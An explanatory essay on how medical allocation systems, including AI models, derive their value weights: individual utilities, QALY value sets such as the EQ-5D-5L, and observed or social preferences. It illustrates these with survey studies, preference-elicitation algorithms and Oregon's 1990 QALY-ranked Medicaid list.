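# Whose preferences should an allocation AI follow: individual utilities, aggregate health metrics or observed public choices

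## Three places an allocation system can get its values

An allocation system is software, or a scoring rule on paper, that ranks people or groups for a resource too scarce for all of them. Transplant services use such systems to choose who gets the next donor organ, health services to choose which treatments to pay for, and some charities to choose where a food delivery goes. The ranking depends on criteria, usually some mix of urgency, expected benefit, age and need. Each criterion has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts in the score, given the range it covers.

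Designers have to take those weights from evidence about what people want or what institutions already do, because blood tests and survival curves don't determine them. This evidence is the system's preference source. Designers can ask individuals how good or bad an outcome would be for them. They can adopt an aggregate metric, most often the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which adds up health across a population. Or they can infer the weights from choices that a hospital, an agency or the public has already made. These three sources can rank the same patients differently.

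### Predicting an outcome and valuing it

An allocation system predicts what will happen to each person with and without the resource, then values those outcomes on one scale. Medical decision analysts used this division in the 1950s, and Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) bring it back for AI models in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, a review for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They separate probability, the chance that an event occurs, from utility, a number for how much somebody values the outcome if it does.

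Yu and colleagues' main case is a 14-year-old boy, short but not extremely so, for whom growth hormone might add a couple of centimetres or nothing. His hormone level peaks at 8 on a test where doctors in the United States consider anything above 10 normal, while doctors in many other countries use a cutoff of 7. Part of the dispute over treating him is about that cutoff, and more data could narrow it. But Yu and colleagues attribute at least as much of the dispute to the trade-off itself. The endocrinologist weighs two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, against a small gain or none. The boy may think even a chance of 2 cm is worth the trouble. The insurer, who pays, may disagree with both. Even if a perfect model predicted a gain of exactly 2 cm, they could still disagree, because the prediction wouldn't settle how much 2 cm is worth.

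A language model also has to get its values from somewhere. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same case in three roles (treating physician, insurance company, the boy's parents) to show how far a user can steer one model towards different values. Without such an instruction, the model still has a default recommendation, which comes from its training text and from the people who wrote and rated sample answers. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, those people were about 40 contractors.

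In practice, prediction and valuation overlap. Because measuring kidney filtration directly is onerous, doctors use a proxy, the eGFR, which they calculate from a blood marker. The result helps determine who qualifies for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the equation for race, Black or non-Black, on the grounds that this made it more accurate. Major hospitals began to object in 2020, partly because the adjustment could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force then recommended an equation refitted without race. Choosing which quantity to predict, and how much accuracy to trade for equity, is a value judgement made before the valuation step begins.

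### What each source measures

An individual utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one person, as that person judges it. The argument for using it is that the patient has to live with the result. But someone has to ask every patient, and then compare the answers of people who may use the same scale differently.

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) measure the total health an allocation produces. They are years of life multiplied by a quality score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten years at a quality of 0.5 make five QALYs, and so do five years in full health, no matter whose years they are.

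An analyst infers observed preferences, which economists also call revealed preferences, from past decisions or from rules already in force, without needing to interview anyone. But Yu and colleagues warn that old utilities may no longer be relevant, or may reflect "pernicious societal biases".

Individual utilities and QALYs are more similar than they look, since the quality scores in a QALY are averages of the answers people gave in interviews with researchers. They differ in whether a given patient's own answer counts or the population's. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual argument for using the population's answer, which is that members of the public pay for the health service and may one day need it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on what the health service in England should fund, takes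 this position, as do similar bodies in Australia and Canada.

The objection to averaging is that it loses information about individual preferences. *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences* (Wickramasekera, Ta and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the average person values a service enough, people who care little for it get it too, and if the average person does not, someone who values it highly goes without. The paper defends averaging on the grounds that the health service promises equal access for equal need, regardless of ability to pay, and that an average fits this promise better than individual willingness to pay does.

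What a person wants for her own health is also different from what she thinks a hospital should do. A woman of 70 might give up three of her next ten years to be rid of arthritis, and still think a hospital should see a child with a mild complaint before an adult with a serious one. The second view can't be deduced from the first. It is a social preference, meaning a view about who should receive a resource when the recipients are other people. Researchers elicit social preferences with separate tools, such as the person trade-off. These preferences also vary between people. Reckers-Droog, van Exel and Brouwer (2018), in *Who should receive treatment?*, matched 261 Dutch adults to three views of priority setting, including one based on an equal right to care and another on effectiveness and efficiency.

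Wickramasekera and colleagues tested whether people value aspects of life differently when choosing for others than when choosing for themselves. They had 1,020 members of a UK online panel choose between two lives for themselves, while another 3,009 chose which of two lives policymakers should try to bring about for a group of other people. The two samples' values for physical health, mental health, loneliness and neighbourhood safety did not differ significantly, but their values for employment and housing differed. For example, people choosing for themselves preferred being retired to caring for a sick relative, while people choosing for others ranked caring above retirement. The results give some support to building QALYs from personal answers, but the support is limited because no respondent had to say who should go without. Each task concerned a single group, which the researchers chose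 deliberately to exclude fairness between groups.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is a rating scale. A respondent marks a health state on a line, for example from 0 for the worst imaginable health to 100 for the best, as in *Health-related quality of life after traumatic brain injury*. To turn the mark into a utility, the analyst also needs to know where the respondent would put being dead. If she puts dead at 10 and the state at 64, the utility is (64 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.6. This method is quick, and almost anyone can do it. But the respondent doesn't have to give up any time or safety, so her mark is weak evidence of what she would sacrifice to avoid the state.

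The standard gamble makes her risk something. The interviewer offers a choice between two options:

- She lives a fixed number of years in the poor health state, for certain.
- She takes a gamble, with probability *p* of living the same number of years in full health and probability 1 − *p* of dying at once.

The interviewer then varies *p* until she has no preference between the two options, and that *p* is the utility of the state. Full health counts as 1 and dead as 0, so the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, and her indifference means that the certain option is worth the same. Someone who would accept at most a 20% risk of death to be rid of a condition gives it a utility of 0.8. But a person who hates gambling will demand a high *p*, which makes her condition look milder than it feels to her.

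In a time trade-off, respondents give up years of life for better health. Devlin and colleagues asked them to imagine ten years in a given health state followed by death, then looked for the shorter life in full health, *t* years, that seemed about as good. The value of the state is *t*/10, so a respondent who is indifferent at five healthy years values it at 0.5. If a state is so bad that a respondent would rather have no years at all, the interviewer adds ten healthy years to the start of both lives and repeats the question, and the formula becomes (*t* − 10)/10. If five healthy years seem as good as ten healthy years followed by ten in the state, its value is −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1. The respondent's attitude to time distorts these values. Someone who cares little about distant years gives them up more readily, which makes the state look worse than it is to her.

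In a discrete choice experiment, respondents see two health states and click on the better one, instead of searching for a point of indifference. Devlin and colleagues gave each person seven such pairs, with no "about the same" button, and left out every pair in which one state was at least as good as the other on all counts. The questions are easy, but the answers yield only relative distances between states, with no zero point. As *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia* explains, analysts have to rescale them, for instance with time trade-off data, so that 0 means dead and 1 means full health.

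All four methods produce elicited, or stated, preferences. With each method, answers can shift with the framing of the question, and people asked to imagine a decade in a wheelchair may misjudge what it would be like to live that way.

### From answers to a value set, and from there to QALYs

The most widely used questionnaire of this kind, the EQ-5D-5L, has five items (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, anxiety or depression) with five levels each, from no problems to extreme problems. That makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states, too many for a survey to cover. Devlin and colleagues interviewed 996 people in England. They collected time trade-off values for 86 of the states, ten per interview, and combined these with the choices between pairs of states. They then used a statistical model to estimate values for the remaining states. The model has 20 parameters, as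 many as there are steps away from "no problems" (four on each of five items).

The result is a value set (or tariff), a table of average quality scores for health states that researchers estimate from a population survey. In this one, a person whose only problem is slight difficulty walking scores 0.950. A person with extreme problems on every item scores −0.285, which means that state is rated worse than being dead.

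NICE declined to recommend that table after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and modelling, and it called for a new study. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) now provides one, based on 1,200 interviews across the United Kingdom and time trade-off valuations of 102 health states. Its worst state scores −0.567, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a plain-language summary from the health economics society ISPOR. Two teams using the same questionnaire, with interviews roughly ten years apart, therefore gave the worst state values that differ by 0.28 on a scale where dead is 0 and full health is 1. Part of that gap may reflect a change in the public, and part is probably due to differences in method.

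The choice of table affects patients because it can change how cost-effective a medicine appears even when the medicine's effects stay the same. In 2026 NICE examined 39 past funding decisions and found that cancer medicines became more cost-effective under the new table, while medicines for other conditions that improved quality of life without extending life became less cost-effective. Higher scores for many states of ill health would explain this pattern, since an extra year with an illness would then count for more and relief from the illness for less. Lamb (2026), writing for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new table.

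An average also hides disagreement. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* describes a survey of about seven minutes from which researchers built a personal value set for each of 50 participants. These sets varied considerably and predicted the participants' own choices between health states with 80% accuracy. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, built such sets for 874 people. One standard reason for relying on population averages is that eliciting each individual's utilities takes too long. That reason seems weaker if a survey takes seven minutes, although this does not affect the argument about who pays for the health service.

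With a value set in hand, the QALY arithmetic is multiplication and subtraction:

QALYs gained = (years with treatment × quality with treatment) − (years without × quality without)

A patient who would live four years at a quality of 0.5 without treatment would have 2.0 QALYs. If treatment would give the same patient six years at 0.8, the total would be 4.8 QALYs, a gain of 2.8. When quality changes over time, the analyst multiplies years by quality for each period and adds the results. For a whole programme, she adds up its patients' gains.

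### The discrete choice model

Choices between pairs need a model to turn them into weights, and the standard one is the discrete choice model:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + e

Each x is an attribute of an option, such as the years a patient would gain, the patient's age or the months already spent waiting. Each w is the weight on that attribute. The error term e covers everything else that affected the choice. The model assumes that people pick the option with the highest score, which, because of e, is sometimes not the one with the highest weighted sum. In the common logit version, the probability of choosing one option over another is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first option's weighted sum minus the second's. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives about 73%, and 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

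Doubling all the weights and the errors would leave every choice unchanged, so the ratios between weights matter more than their absolute size. Wickramasekera and colleagues therefore compare each weight in their seven-attribute model with the weight on household spending money, and report how much money a respondent would trade for, say, good housing.

The same equation applies whether the choices come from a survey or a hospital's records. In a survey, each answer is one row of data, and the researcher designs the options, so age can vary independently of urgency. In hospital records, each row is a decision to take one patient over others, described by whatever attributes the staff recorded. These decisions had real stakes, but they are harder to interpret. If the sickest candidates are also the oldest, the fit cannot separate the weight on sickness from the weight on age. If a surgeon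 passed over a patient because no bed was free, and nobody recorded that, the fit may attribute the refusal to the patient's characteristics.

A single fixed weight on age, whatever data it comes from, cannot express how the importance of age depends on the rest of the case. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treats triage as a function that takes two patients and returns the one the doctor should see first. He notes that a two-week-old with heart valve disease typically goes before a 50-year-old with the same disease, while a six-year-old with slightly abnormal blood fats would probably wait behind a 50-year-old with untreated abnormal blood fats. A modeller can add terms for combinations, such as age times severity, but estimating each extra term requires data on more choices. Kohane also doubts that there is one correct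 function, because experts disagree about such pairs. In his own experiments, he used his own clinical judgements as the standard.

Designers can also skip the fitting and ask experts to compare the criteria themselves in pairs, as the analytic hierarchy process does.

### Alternatives to measuring utilities directly

Yu and colleagues end their review with alternatives to interviewing people about their preferences, which they say is hard to scale, sensitive to framing and mostly confined to controlled studies. One is decision curve analysis, which evaluates a predictive model without asking anyone for a utility. It starts from the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 10% is willing to do nine needless biopsies to find one cancer. The analyst counts the model's correct alarms, subtracts one-ninth of a correct alarm for each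 false one, and repeats the calculation with the matching weight for every threshold a reasonable doctor might hold. If one model does best across the whole range, nobody needs to agree on the threshold. This suits a test that everyone can have, but when many candidates need one liver, somebody has to come first, and comparing models across all reasonable trade-offs doesn't determine who.

The other route is to learn the values from data. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions bring the most reward, and a reward function scores how desirable each situation is. Language model developers fit their reward functions to human rankings of the models' outputs, much as health economists fit discrete choice models to choices between patients. Yu and colleagues say it is challenging to write a reward function for medicine because clinical situations and patients vary so much. Even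 a function that fitted its data perfectly would reflect the preferences of whoever did the ranking, so someone still has to choose those people.

### Three patients and one treatment slot

An example with invented numbers compares the three sources. Patients A, B and C need the same treatment, but there is only one slot. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the treatment doesn't lengthen anyone's life. It would improve ten years of A's life, 14 of B's and six of C's.

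| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of benefit | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Quality by own rating, without → with treatment | 0.4 → 0.9 | 0.7 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.6 |
| Gain by own rating | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Quality by public value set, without → with treatment | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.5 |
| Gain by public value set (QALYs) | 3.0 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

A gains most by the patients' own ratings, with 10 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 5.0, while B gains most by the public value set, with 14 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 5.6. The rankings differ because A finds the illness worse than the public imagines, and B finds it less bad. A hospital that has always treated the sickest first picks C, who gains least by both measures.

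A more accurate forecast of B's benefit would not necessarily settle which patient to choose. By the patients' own ratings, B would need more than 25 years of benefit to rank above A, but by the public value set, anything over 7.5 years is enough. For any forecast between 7.5 and 25 years, the two sources therefore lead to different choices, and a more accurate model would only make each result more certain.

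Each ranking also depends on an assumption the table doesn't show. Ranking A's 5.0 above B's 2.8 assumes that a tenth of a point means the same to both. Both scales run from dead to full health, but no interview can show that full health is worth as much to A as it is to B. The public value set avoids this problem by giving everyone the same score for the same health state, but it overrules A about A's own illness. None of these figures measures a social preference. If A were asked who should get the slot, setting A's own claim aside, A might well say C.

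The hospital's record has two problems, although it looks the simplest of the three sources to use. If the hospital has always followed its rule, fitting a discrete choice model to its files gives no finite weight on sickness, because a larger weight always fits a perfect record slightly better. The rule also becomes ambiguous when a second slot opens, because A is sicker than B by the patients' own ratings (0.4 against 0.7) but less sick by the public value set (0.6 against 0.5). Applying "sickest first" then requires a measure of sickness from one of the other two sources.

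## Asking people about their own health and about who should be treated

A QALY calculation uses a number about one person's health to choose between people. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this step by asking people both how bad a condition is and who should be treated, and have often found that the answers disagree.

### The person trade-off

The usual tool is the person trade-off, in which respondents say how many patients cured of condition X would be as good as one patient cured of condition Y. They decide for other people, typically in the role of a panel member who has to fund one of two programmes.

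Suppose a respondent thinks nine years in full health are as good as ten years with a bad knee. This time trade-off gives life with a bad knee a utility of 0.9, so a cure adds 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 QALYs for each year the patient lives. Saving a dying person and returning them to full health adds 1 − 0 = 1 QALY per year. If everyone involved would live equally long, ten knee cures add as much as one rescue, and a hospital that maximises QALYs should prefer 11 cures to one rescue. The respondent may be appalled by this, and might ask for 1,000 cures or say that no number is enough. She was asked only how much of her own life she would give up to avoid a bad knee, so she never agreed that a stranger should die so that 11 other people could walk comfortably.

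*Trading people versus trading time* (Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) reports that nearly all earlier comparisons of this kind found such a gap, with respondents requiring more cures to match one life saved than their utilities implied. The gap takes a different form when both groups of patients would otherwise die. If paraplegia has a utility of 0.8, saving a person who has it produces 80% as many QALYs as saving someone who can walk. But in earlier surveys the median respondent valued the two groups' lives equally or almost equally.

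### Sixty-four people thinking aloud

To find out why, Damschroder and colleagues interviewed 64 adults in and around a small city in the American Midwest, most of them recruited at an airport, a laundromat and a veterans' hospital. They asked the participants to think aloud as they answered.

Each interview began with a time trade-off question about two friends, both aged 30. In two of the three versions, one friend would live 50 years with paraplegia and the other would live fewer years in perfect health. The interviewer varied the length of the shorter life until the participant couldn't say who was better off. The third version compared severe shortness of breath with moderate leg pain. After one or two unrelated questions, participants answered a person trade-off question about the same conditions.

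The researchers then used each time trade-off to predict the person trade-off. A participant who thought 40 healthy years as good as 50 with paraplegia gave paraplegia a utility of 40/50 = 0.8. She should therefore have judged saving 100/0.8 = 125 people with paraplegia as good as saving 100 healthy people, and preventing paraplegia in 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 people as good as saving 100 lives.

| How many patients in the first group equal 100 in the second? | Predicted (median) | Actual (median) | Middle half of actual answers |
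|---|---|---|---|
| Saving people with paraplegia / saving healthy people (22 participants) | 130 | 100 | 100 to 100 |
| Preventing paraplegia / saving healthy people (22) | 176 | 135 | 100 to 3,250 |
| Curing leg pain / curing shortness of breath (20) | 323 | 650 | 250 to no finite number |

Only the first gap was statistically significant. In that version, 91% of participants valued the two groups' lives equally when asked directly, but their time trade-offs implied equal value in only 25% of cases. One woman said the lives were equal even though she preferred less than a day in perfect health to 50 years with paraplegia, which puts her utility for paraplegia close to zero.

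Damschroder and colleagues attribute part of the difference to principles unrelated to maximising QALYs. In the version about saving two groups, 68% of participants raised such a principle during the person trade-off, usually that lives are equal, and 5% did so during the time trade-off. Participants' point of view also changed, with nearly half imagining themselves with paraplegia during the time trade-off but only 9% during the person trade-off. In the other two versions, hardly anyone mentioned equality, and most participants talked about quality of life in both tasks.

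The medians also suggest that no single utility for paraplegia fits both of the first two rows. Valuing the two groups' lives equally requires a utility of 1, which would make preventing paraplegia worthless. But treating the prevention of 135 cases as equal to saving 100 lives implies a utility of 1 − 100/135, or about 0.26. A designer can't repair the QALY by finding a better score for paraplegia, because people seem to count the disability when they value preventing it but ignore it when they decide whose life to save.

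However, this comparison is between different people, and the sample was small and haphazard. Half of the first group came from the airport and none of the others did. The two groups who answered the same time trade-off about paraplegia gave medians that work out at about 0.77 and 0.43. Also, 20 people are too few to show that the two methods agree when answers are as scattered as those in the third row.

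### Fewer patients treated, more groups included

People also give up health to spread care more widely. In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in a Setting of Budget Constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked 568 prospective jurors, 74 medical ethicists and 73 experts in medical decision making to choose a screening test for colon cancer. The budget would cover either a cheap test for everyone, preventing 1,000 deaths, or a more effective test for half the population, preventing 1,100. Among the jurors, 56% chose the cheap test, as did 53% of the ethicists and 41% of the decision experts.

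If a lottery picked the half who got the better test, each person would have a higher chance of avoiding death from colon cancer than if everyone got the cheap test. Someone thinking only of her own survival should therefore prefer the lottery. The people who chose the cheap test were willing to accept 100 more deaths so that nobody went without screening.

People's answers might change once they have thought the question through. McKie, Shrimpton and colleagues (2009), in *Treatment costs and priority setting in health care*, held six group discussions in Australia with 41 participants, including social workers, tradesmen and students, about patients who were equally ill but cost different amounts to treat. At first six participants agreed that low-cost patients should have priority because the money would then help more people. After discussion nine agreed, 30 rejected the principle and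 two couldn't decide. But half of those 30 accepted that cost should matter when it was extremely high.

The participants then divided a hospital budget of $12 million between two diseases. Treatment cost $40,000 per patient for one disease and $20,000 for the other, and a screen showed how many patients would and would not be treated under each split.

| High-cost patients treated | Low-cost patients treated | Total treated | Participants choosing this split |
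|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 3 |
| 50 | 500 | 550 | 7 |
| 100 | 400 | 500 | 14 |
| 150 | 300 | 450 | 8 |
| 200 | 200 | 400 | 6 |

Another two people preferred first come, first served, one couldn't choose, and nobody wanted to treat more high-cost than low-cost patients. Under the most popular split, the hospital treats 100 fewer people than it could. Its supporters said the high-cost patients should keep some chance of treatment. Maximizing a weighted sum of patients treated can't single out this split, because with fixed weights the best choice is to spend everything on one disease. If the weights match the costs, all splits score equally. To reproduce the popular answer, a designer needs a rule that gives more weight to the first few patients treated in a neglected group than to later ones.

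### British and Dutch surveys of priorities

Larger surveys can give better evidence of how common such views are. Morrell, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *What Aspects of Illness Influence Public Preferences for Healthcare Priority Setting?*, ran a discrete choice experiment with 905 members of a UK online panel. Each respondent chose 15 times which of two conditions should get a new treatment. The conditions varied in the health gained from treatment and in five features of the illness, such as life expectancy and reliance on care. The researchers expected people to favour the more distressing conditions.

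Respondents favoured conditions that had no existing treatment. The estimated weight was 0.33 for "only treatment" and −0.24 for a condition where patients already had a choice of treatments, a difference of 0.57. Between one and five QALYs, each extra QALY added about 0.11, so respondents would give up roughly 5.2 QALYs (0.57 ÷ 0.11) to treat the condition with no existing treatment.

On the other features, respondents didn't show the expected preference for treating worse conditions. On average, they preferred treating conditions that doctors could already cure to treating those that kill within two years, and would have needed more than 15 extra QALYs to choose the fatal one. English policy at the time gave extra weight to treatments at the end of life, and has since moved to weights for severity. The figure of 15 is unreliable, though, because it extrapolates beyond the largest gain on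 offer, which was ten QALYs, and raising the gain from five to ten hardly affected people's choices. Morrell and colleagues also raise the possibility that some people read the prognosis as the result of the new treatment, although the wording of every question contradicted this.

The average also combines two opposing views and describes neither. When Morrell and colleagues sorted respondents by their pattern of choices, one subgroup gave priority to the worse condition on every feature.

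In the Netherlands, Reckers-Droog and colleagues compared people's stated principles with their choices. Of their respondents, 64.5% best matched the view that everyone has an equal right to care, and 7.1% the view centred on effectiveness and efficiency. But 75.9% of all respondents, and about seven in ten of those with the equal-right view, prioritised one group over another in at least one of four scenarios. Of those willing to choose, 92% preferred a three-point gain in quality of life for one group to a one-point gain for another, and 94% put children before the elderly.

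Respondents could decline to choose, and in each scenario about half the sample or more did. Morrell and colleagues' survey did not offer that option. A system trained on forced choices would record preferences from people who would have refused to rank the two patients if allowed.

### Lotteries and earlier allocations

Questions that ask people to pick A or B also exclude the answer that both should have a chance. Yang, Melkonyan and Safra (2025), in *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources*, surveyed 301 people between 2020 and 2022 and let them divide the probability of getting a medical resource between two patients of different ages. They found strong support for weighted lotteries, in which each patient's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. Of the respondents, 17% chose equal chances, 63% favoured the younger patient and 20% favoured the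 older.

If a 30-year-old's claim is three times as strong as a 70-year-old's, a weighted lottery gives them chances of 75% and 25%, while a ranking gives the 30-year-old the resource every time. In a pairwise comparison, someone who wants a 60:40 lottery favoring the young and someone who wants the young always to win both choose the younger patient, so fitting a model to their answers won't reveal the difference.

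Most surveys also describe a single decision, with no history. In *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, Chen, Williams and colleagues give the example of Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, a storm-damaged hospital that couldn't evacuate all its patients. Over several days the staff shifted from putting the most vulnerable first to trying to save as much as possible overall. To study such shifts, the researchers had 33 crowd workers imagine an epidemic with a scarce cure. Each worker answered 20 questions, each comparing two plans for distributing the cure in phases among groups such as the elderly, caregivers and essential workers.

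Their model gives each group a weight *w* and a threshold *c*. If *x* is the share of the group already cured, the value of a plan is the sum over groups of

*w* × min(*x*, *c*)

so further doses for a group add nothing once its cured share reaches *c*. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 3 and a threshold of 0.4, and the elderly a weight of 2 and a threshold of 0.8. Curing another 1% of caregivers is worth more than curing another 1% of the elderly until 40% of caregivers are cured, and after that the elderly come first. No fixed ranking of the groups can express this.

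On average, participants put caregivers first while few people had received the cure, then gave more priority to the elderly and to people who had followed public health advice. Chen and colleagues do not claim that this result is statistically significant. With positive weights, their formula also lets a group's claim weaken, but never strengthen, as its members get the cure, so the data could not have shown the opposite pattern. Participants' written reasons provide better support, as they broadly matched the priorities the model inferred.

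### Learning a COVID-19 policy from a few answers

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested whether software could find a policy that a person likes by asking them only a few questions. The policies ranked COVID-19 patients for critical care beds by age and days waited. The researchers simulated 25 such policies using UK data from April to July 2020 and described each by 16 outcomes, including life-years saved and, for each of six age groups, the chances of survival and of getting a bed.

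The algorithm models a person's score for a policy as a weighted sum of the policy's outcomes. It starts with every set of non-negative weights that add up to 1, and after each answer it discards the sets that conflict with that answer, with some allowance for mistakes. It then picks the next question to make the policy it finally recommends as good as possible in the worst case, across all possible answers and remaining weights.

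In the experiment, 193 crowd workers each answered ten questions chosen this way and ten chosen at random, in varying order. They then compared the two resulting policies without knowing which was which. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 (61%) chose the policy from the algorithm's questions and 61 (39%) chose the policy from the random ones. Johnston and colleagues report this gap as a 21% improvement. So well-chosen questions do help, though random ones often led to the policy that the person liked better.

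The test didn't establish that either policy was anyone's favourite among the 25, or that the participants were the right people to ask. About half said they worked in healthcare, and 78% were under 40, which matters when the policies differ in how they treat old people. Two-thirds gave a sequence of answers that nobody else gave. But ten questions with three possible replies each allow 59,049 sequences, so even people with similar values would often differ somewhere. The algorithm still finds a policy for each person, while a hospital can run only one.

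Pinho and Leal, in *An intelligent community-based system for healthcare prioritisation*, built one system for everybody. They collected pairwise comparisons from 1,984 people in Portugal, 44% of them university students, on nine criteria including pain, risk of death, waiting time, age and parenthood. They averaged the answers into one score per hypothetical patient on a five-point scale, labelled patients above the midpoint of 3 as priority and those below as non-priority, and trained a classifier on the labels. Clinical need, expected benefit, waiting time and age influenced its output most, and lifestyle and social role least.

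That procedure discards much of what the surveys in this field have found. It gives the same label to an average of 3.1 from a divided public and an average of 4.9 from a nearly unanimous one. It also doesn't rank patients who share a label, so it can't help a doctor choose between two priority patients who need the same bed.

### Why not use the patients' own utilities?

The respondents in all these surveys aren't waiting for the treatment in question. An allocation system could use the recipients' own utilities instead, but this poses three difficulties.

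Patients who have adapted to a condition tend to rate it higher than the public does. People who imagine paraplegia seem to think of the first terrible weeks. Damschroder and colleagues cite two studies in which respondents put much less value on saving people who would be newly paraplegic than on saving people who were already paraplegic. They also cite a later study in which the gap narrowed once respondents thought about their own ability to adapt. Suppose the public rates a disability at 0.5, the people who have it rate it at 0.8, and a patient has 20 years to live. A cure is worth 20 × 0.5 = 10 QALYs by the public's score and 20 × 0.2 = 4 by the patients'. Saving the patient's life without curing the disability is worth 10 by the public's score and 16 by the patients'. Using patients' answers therefore gives them higher priority for lifesaving treatment but lower priority for a cure,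 where someone who has coped well would lose her place to someone who hasn't.

Nobody can check one person's utility scale against another's, because doubling all of a patient's utilities would not change any of her choices. If treatment would raise one patient's utility by 0.3 and another's by 0.4, the second seems to gain more, but doubling the first patient's scale reverses the order (0.6 against 0.4). Analysts can reasonably get around this by setting dead at 0 and full health at 1 for everybody, but that decision comes from their own ethics and not from the patients' answers. In a person trade-off, the respondent compares the patients, but analysts then face a similar choice about how to combine the answers of different respondents.

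People can also exaggerate when they stand to gain from their answer. In the same example, A came first by own ratings with a gain of 5.0, ahead of B, who rated life with the illness at 0.7. If B had said 0.5 instead, the gain would have been 14 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 5.6, and B would have got the slot. Doctors can't check a rating the way they can check a blood test, so once patients learn how the score works, honest patients lose places to those who exaggerate. A public survey mostly avoids this, since no respondent's treatment depends on it, though people with a stake may be keener to take part. Morrell and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why their sample reported worse health than the UK average.

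### Are social preferences any more reliable?

A defender of QALYs can reply that social preferences reflect framing, poor arithmetic and prejudice rather than considered values. The evidence for framing is fairly strong. McKie and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which a year of life cost twice as much for Andrew as for John, and 74% of respondents split the budget so that both gained the same number of years. After learning that Andrew would spend those years on dialysis, 84% kept to their answer, so at least 58% still wanted equal years. But when another group heard about the dialysis from the start, only 29% chose equal years. Both groups had the same facts, so the order in which they learned them seems to have changed the result. Studies of kidney allocation have also found that answers vary when researchers repeat a question.

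Poor arithmetic is a more plausible explanation for some survey results than for others. The median respondent in Morrell and colleagues' data finished all 15 choices in four minutes, so it is hard to read much into the flat response to larger health gains. Poor arithmetic is a weak explanation for the Australian discussions, because McKie and colleagues' participants could see how many patients each split would leave untreated and explained in their own words that they were giving up some treatment for the sake of fairness. Support for the most efficient option fell from nine people to three when the numbers were shown on screen, though the wider choice of compromises may explain part of the drop.

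Prejudice is harder to separate from principle. Among the Dutch respondents who were willing to choose, nine in ten gave people whose risk came from bad luck priority over people whose risk came from an unhealthy lifestyle. Daily smokers were much less likely to agree. This difference could come from smokers defending their interests or from non-smokers looking down on them. Self-interest doesn't explain everything, since people with children were less likely than others to put children first. In the Midwest interviews, one participant moved away from prejudice, first wanting to favour people without paraplegia, then comparing this with choosing by race or sex and deciding that people with and without paraplegia were the same.

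A designer could remove the answers that look prejudiced, but would need a principle from outside the survey to identify them. Using own-health utilities instead wouldn't avoid framing effects, because answers to time trade-offs and standard gambles also shift with the wording. Even if the utility for paraplegia were measured perfectly, a hospital would still have to decide whether to count it when choosing whose life to save.

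## Ranking treatments by QALYs in Oregon and England

In 1990 officials in Oregon ranked almost every medical treatment by how much health it would produce per dollar. They wanted to use the list to decide which treatments the state's Medicaid programme, public insurance for people on low incomes, would cover. The dispute that led to the ranking began in 1987, when the legislature stopped funding organ transplants to pay for prenatal care for about 1,200 women and basic care for 1,800 children. A seven-year-old boy with leukaemia died while his family was trying to raise $100,000 for a transplant, although he was not medically eligible for one when he died. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, recounted this history in a 1992 evaluation, which Terdal (2024) later presented to Oregon's legislators in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted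 Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

Under a 1989 law, Oregon planned to insure everyone below the poverty line and, when money ran short, to cut the least important services instead of removing people from coverage. An independent Health Services Commission, with five doctors among its 11 members, had to decide which services were least important.

### The list of 1990

The commission ranked pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and appendectomy. Clinicians proposed about 1,600 pairs, which the commission merged into 709. For each pair, volunteer groups of clinicians estimated the chances, with and without the treatment, that a typical patient would five years later be in perfect health, in one of three states of ill health, or dead.

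The values came from a telephone survey. According to *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the OTA evaluation, interviewers made about 4,500 calls to complete 1,001 interviews. Respondents rated six limits on daily functioning and 23 symptoms, imagining each as permanent, on a scale from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). The commission turned the average answers into deductions from a full score of 1. The deduction was 0.373 for needing a walker or a wheelchair that one controls oneself, and 0.062 for being limited in recreation.

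The commission then calculated a cost per unit of benefit for every pair:

*C* / (*NB* × *D*)

*C* is the cost of treatment, *NB* (net benefit) is the patient's expected quality score with treatment minus the expected score without it, and *D* is the number of years the benefit lasts. OTA gives the example of surgery for children with chronic ear infections. Clinicians thought surgery would raise a child's chance of perfect health from 50% to 91%. With the remaining outcomes weighted by the survey answers, the net benefit was 0.241. Over 69 years, this gives 16.63 QALYs, so the $1,500 operation cost about $90 per QALY.

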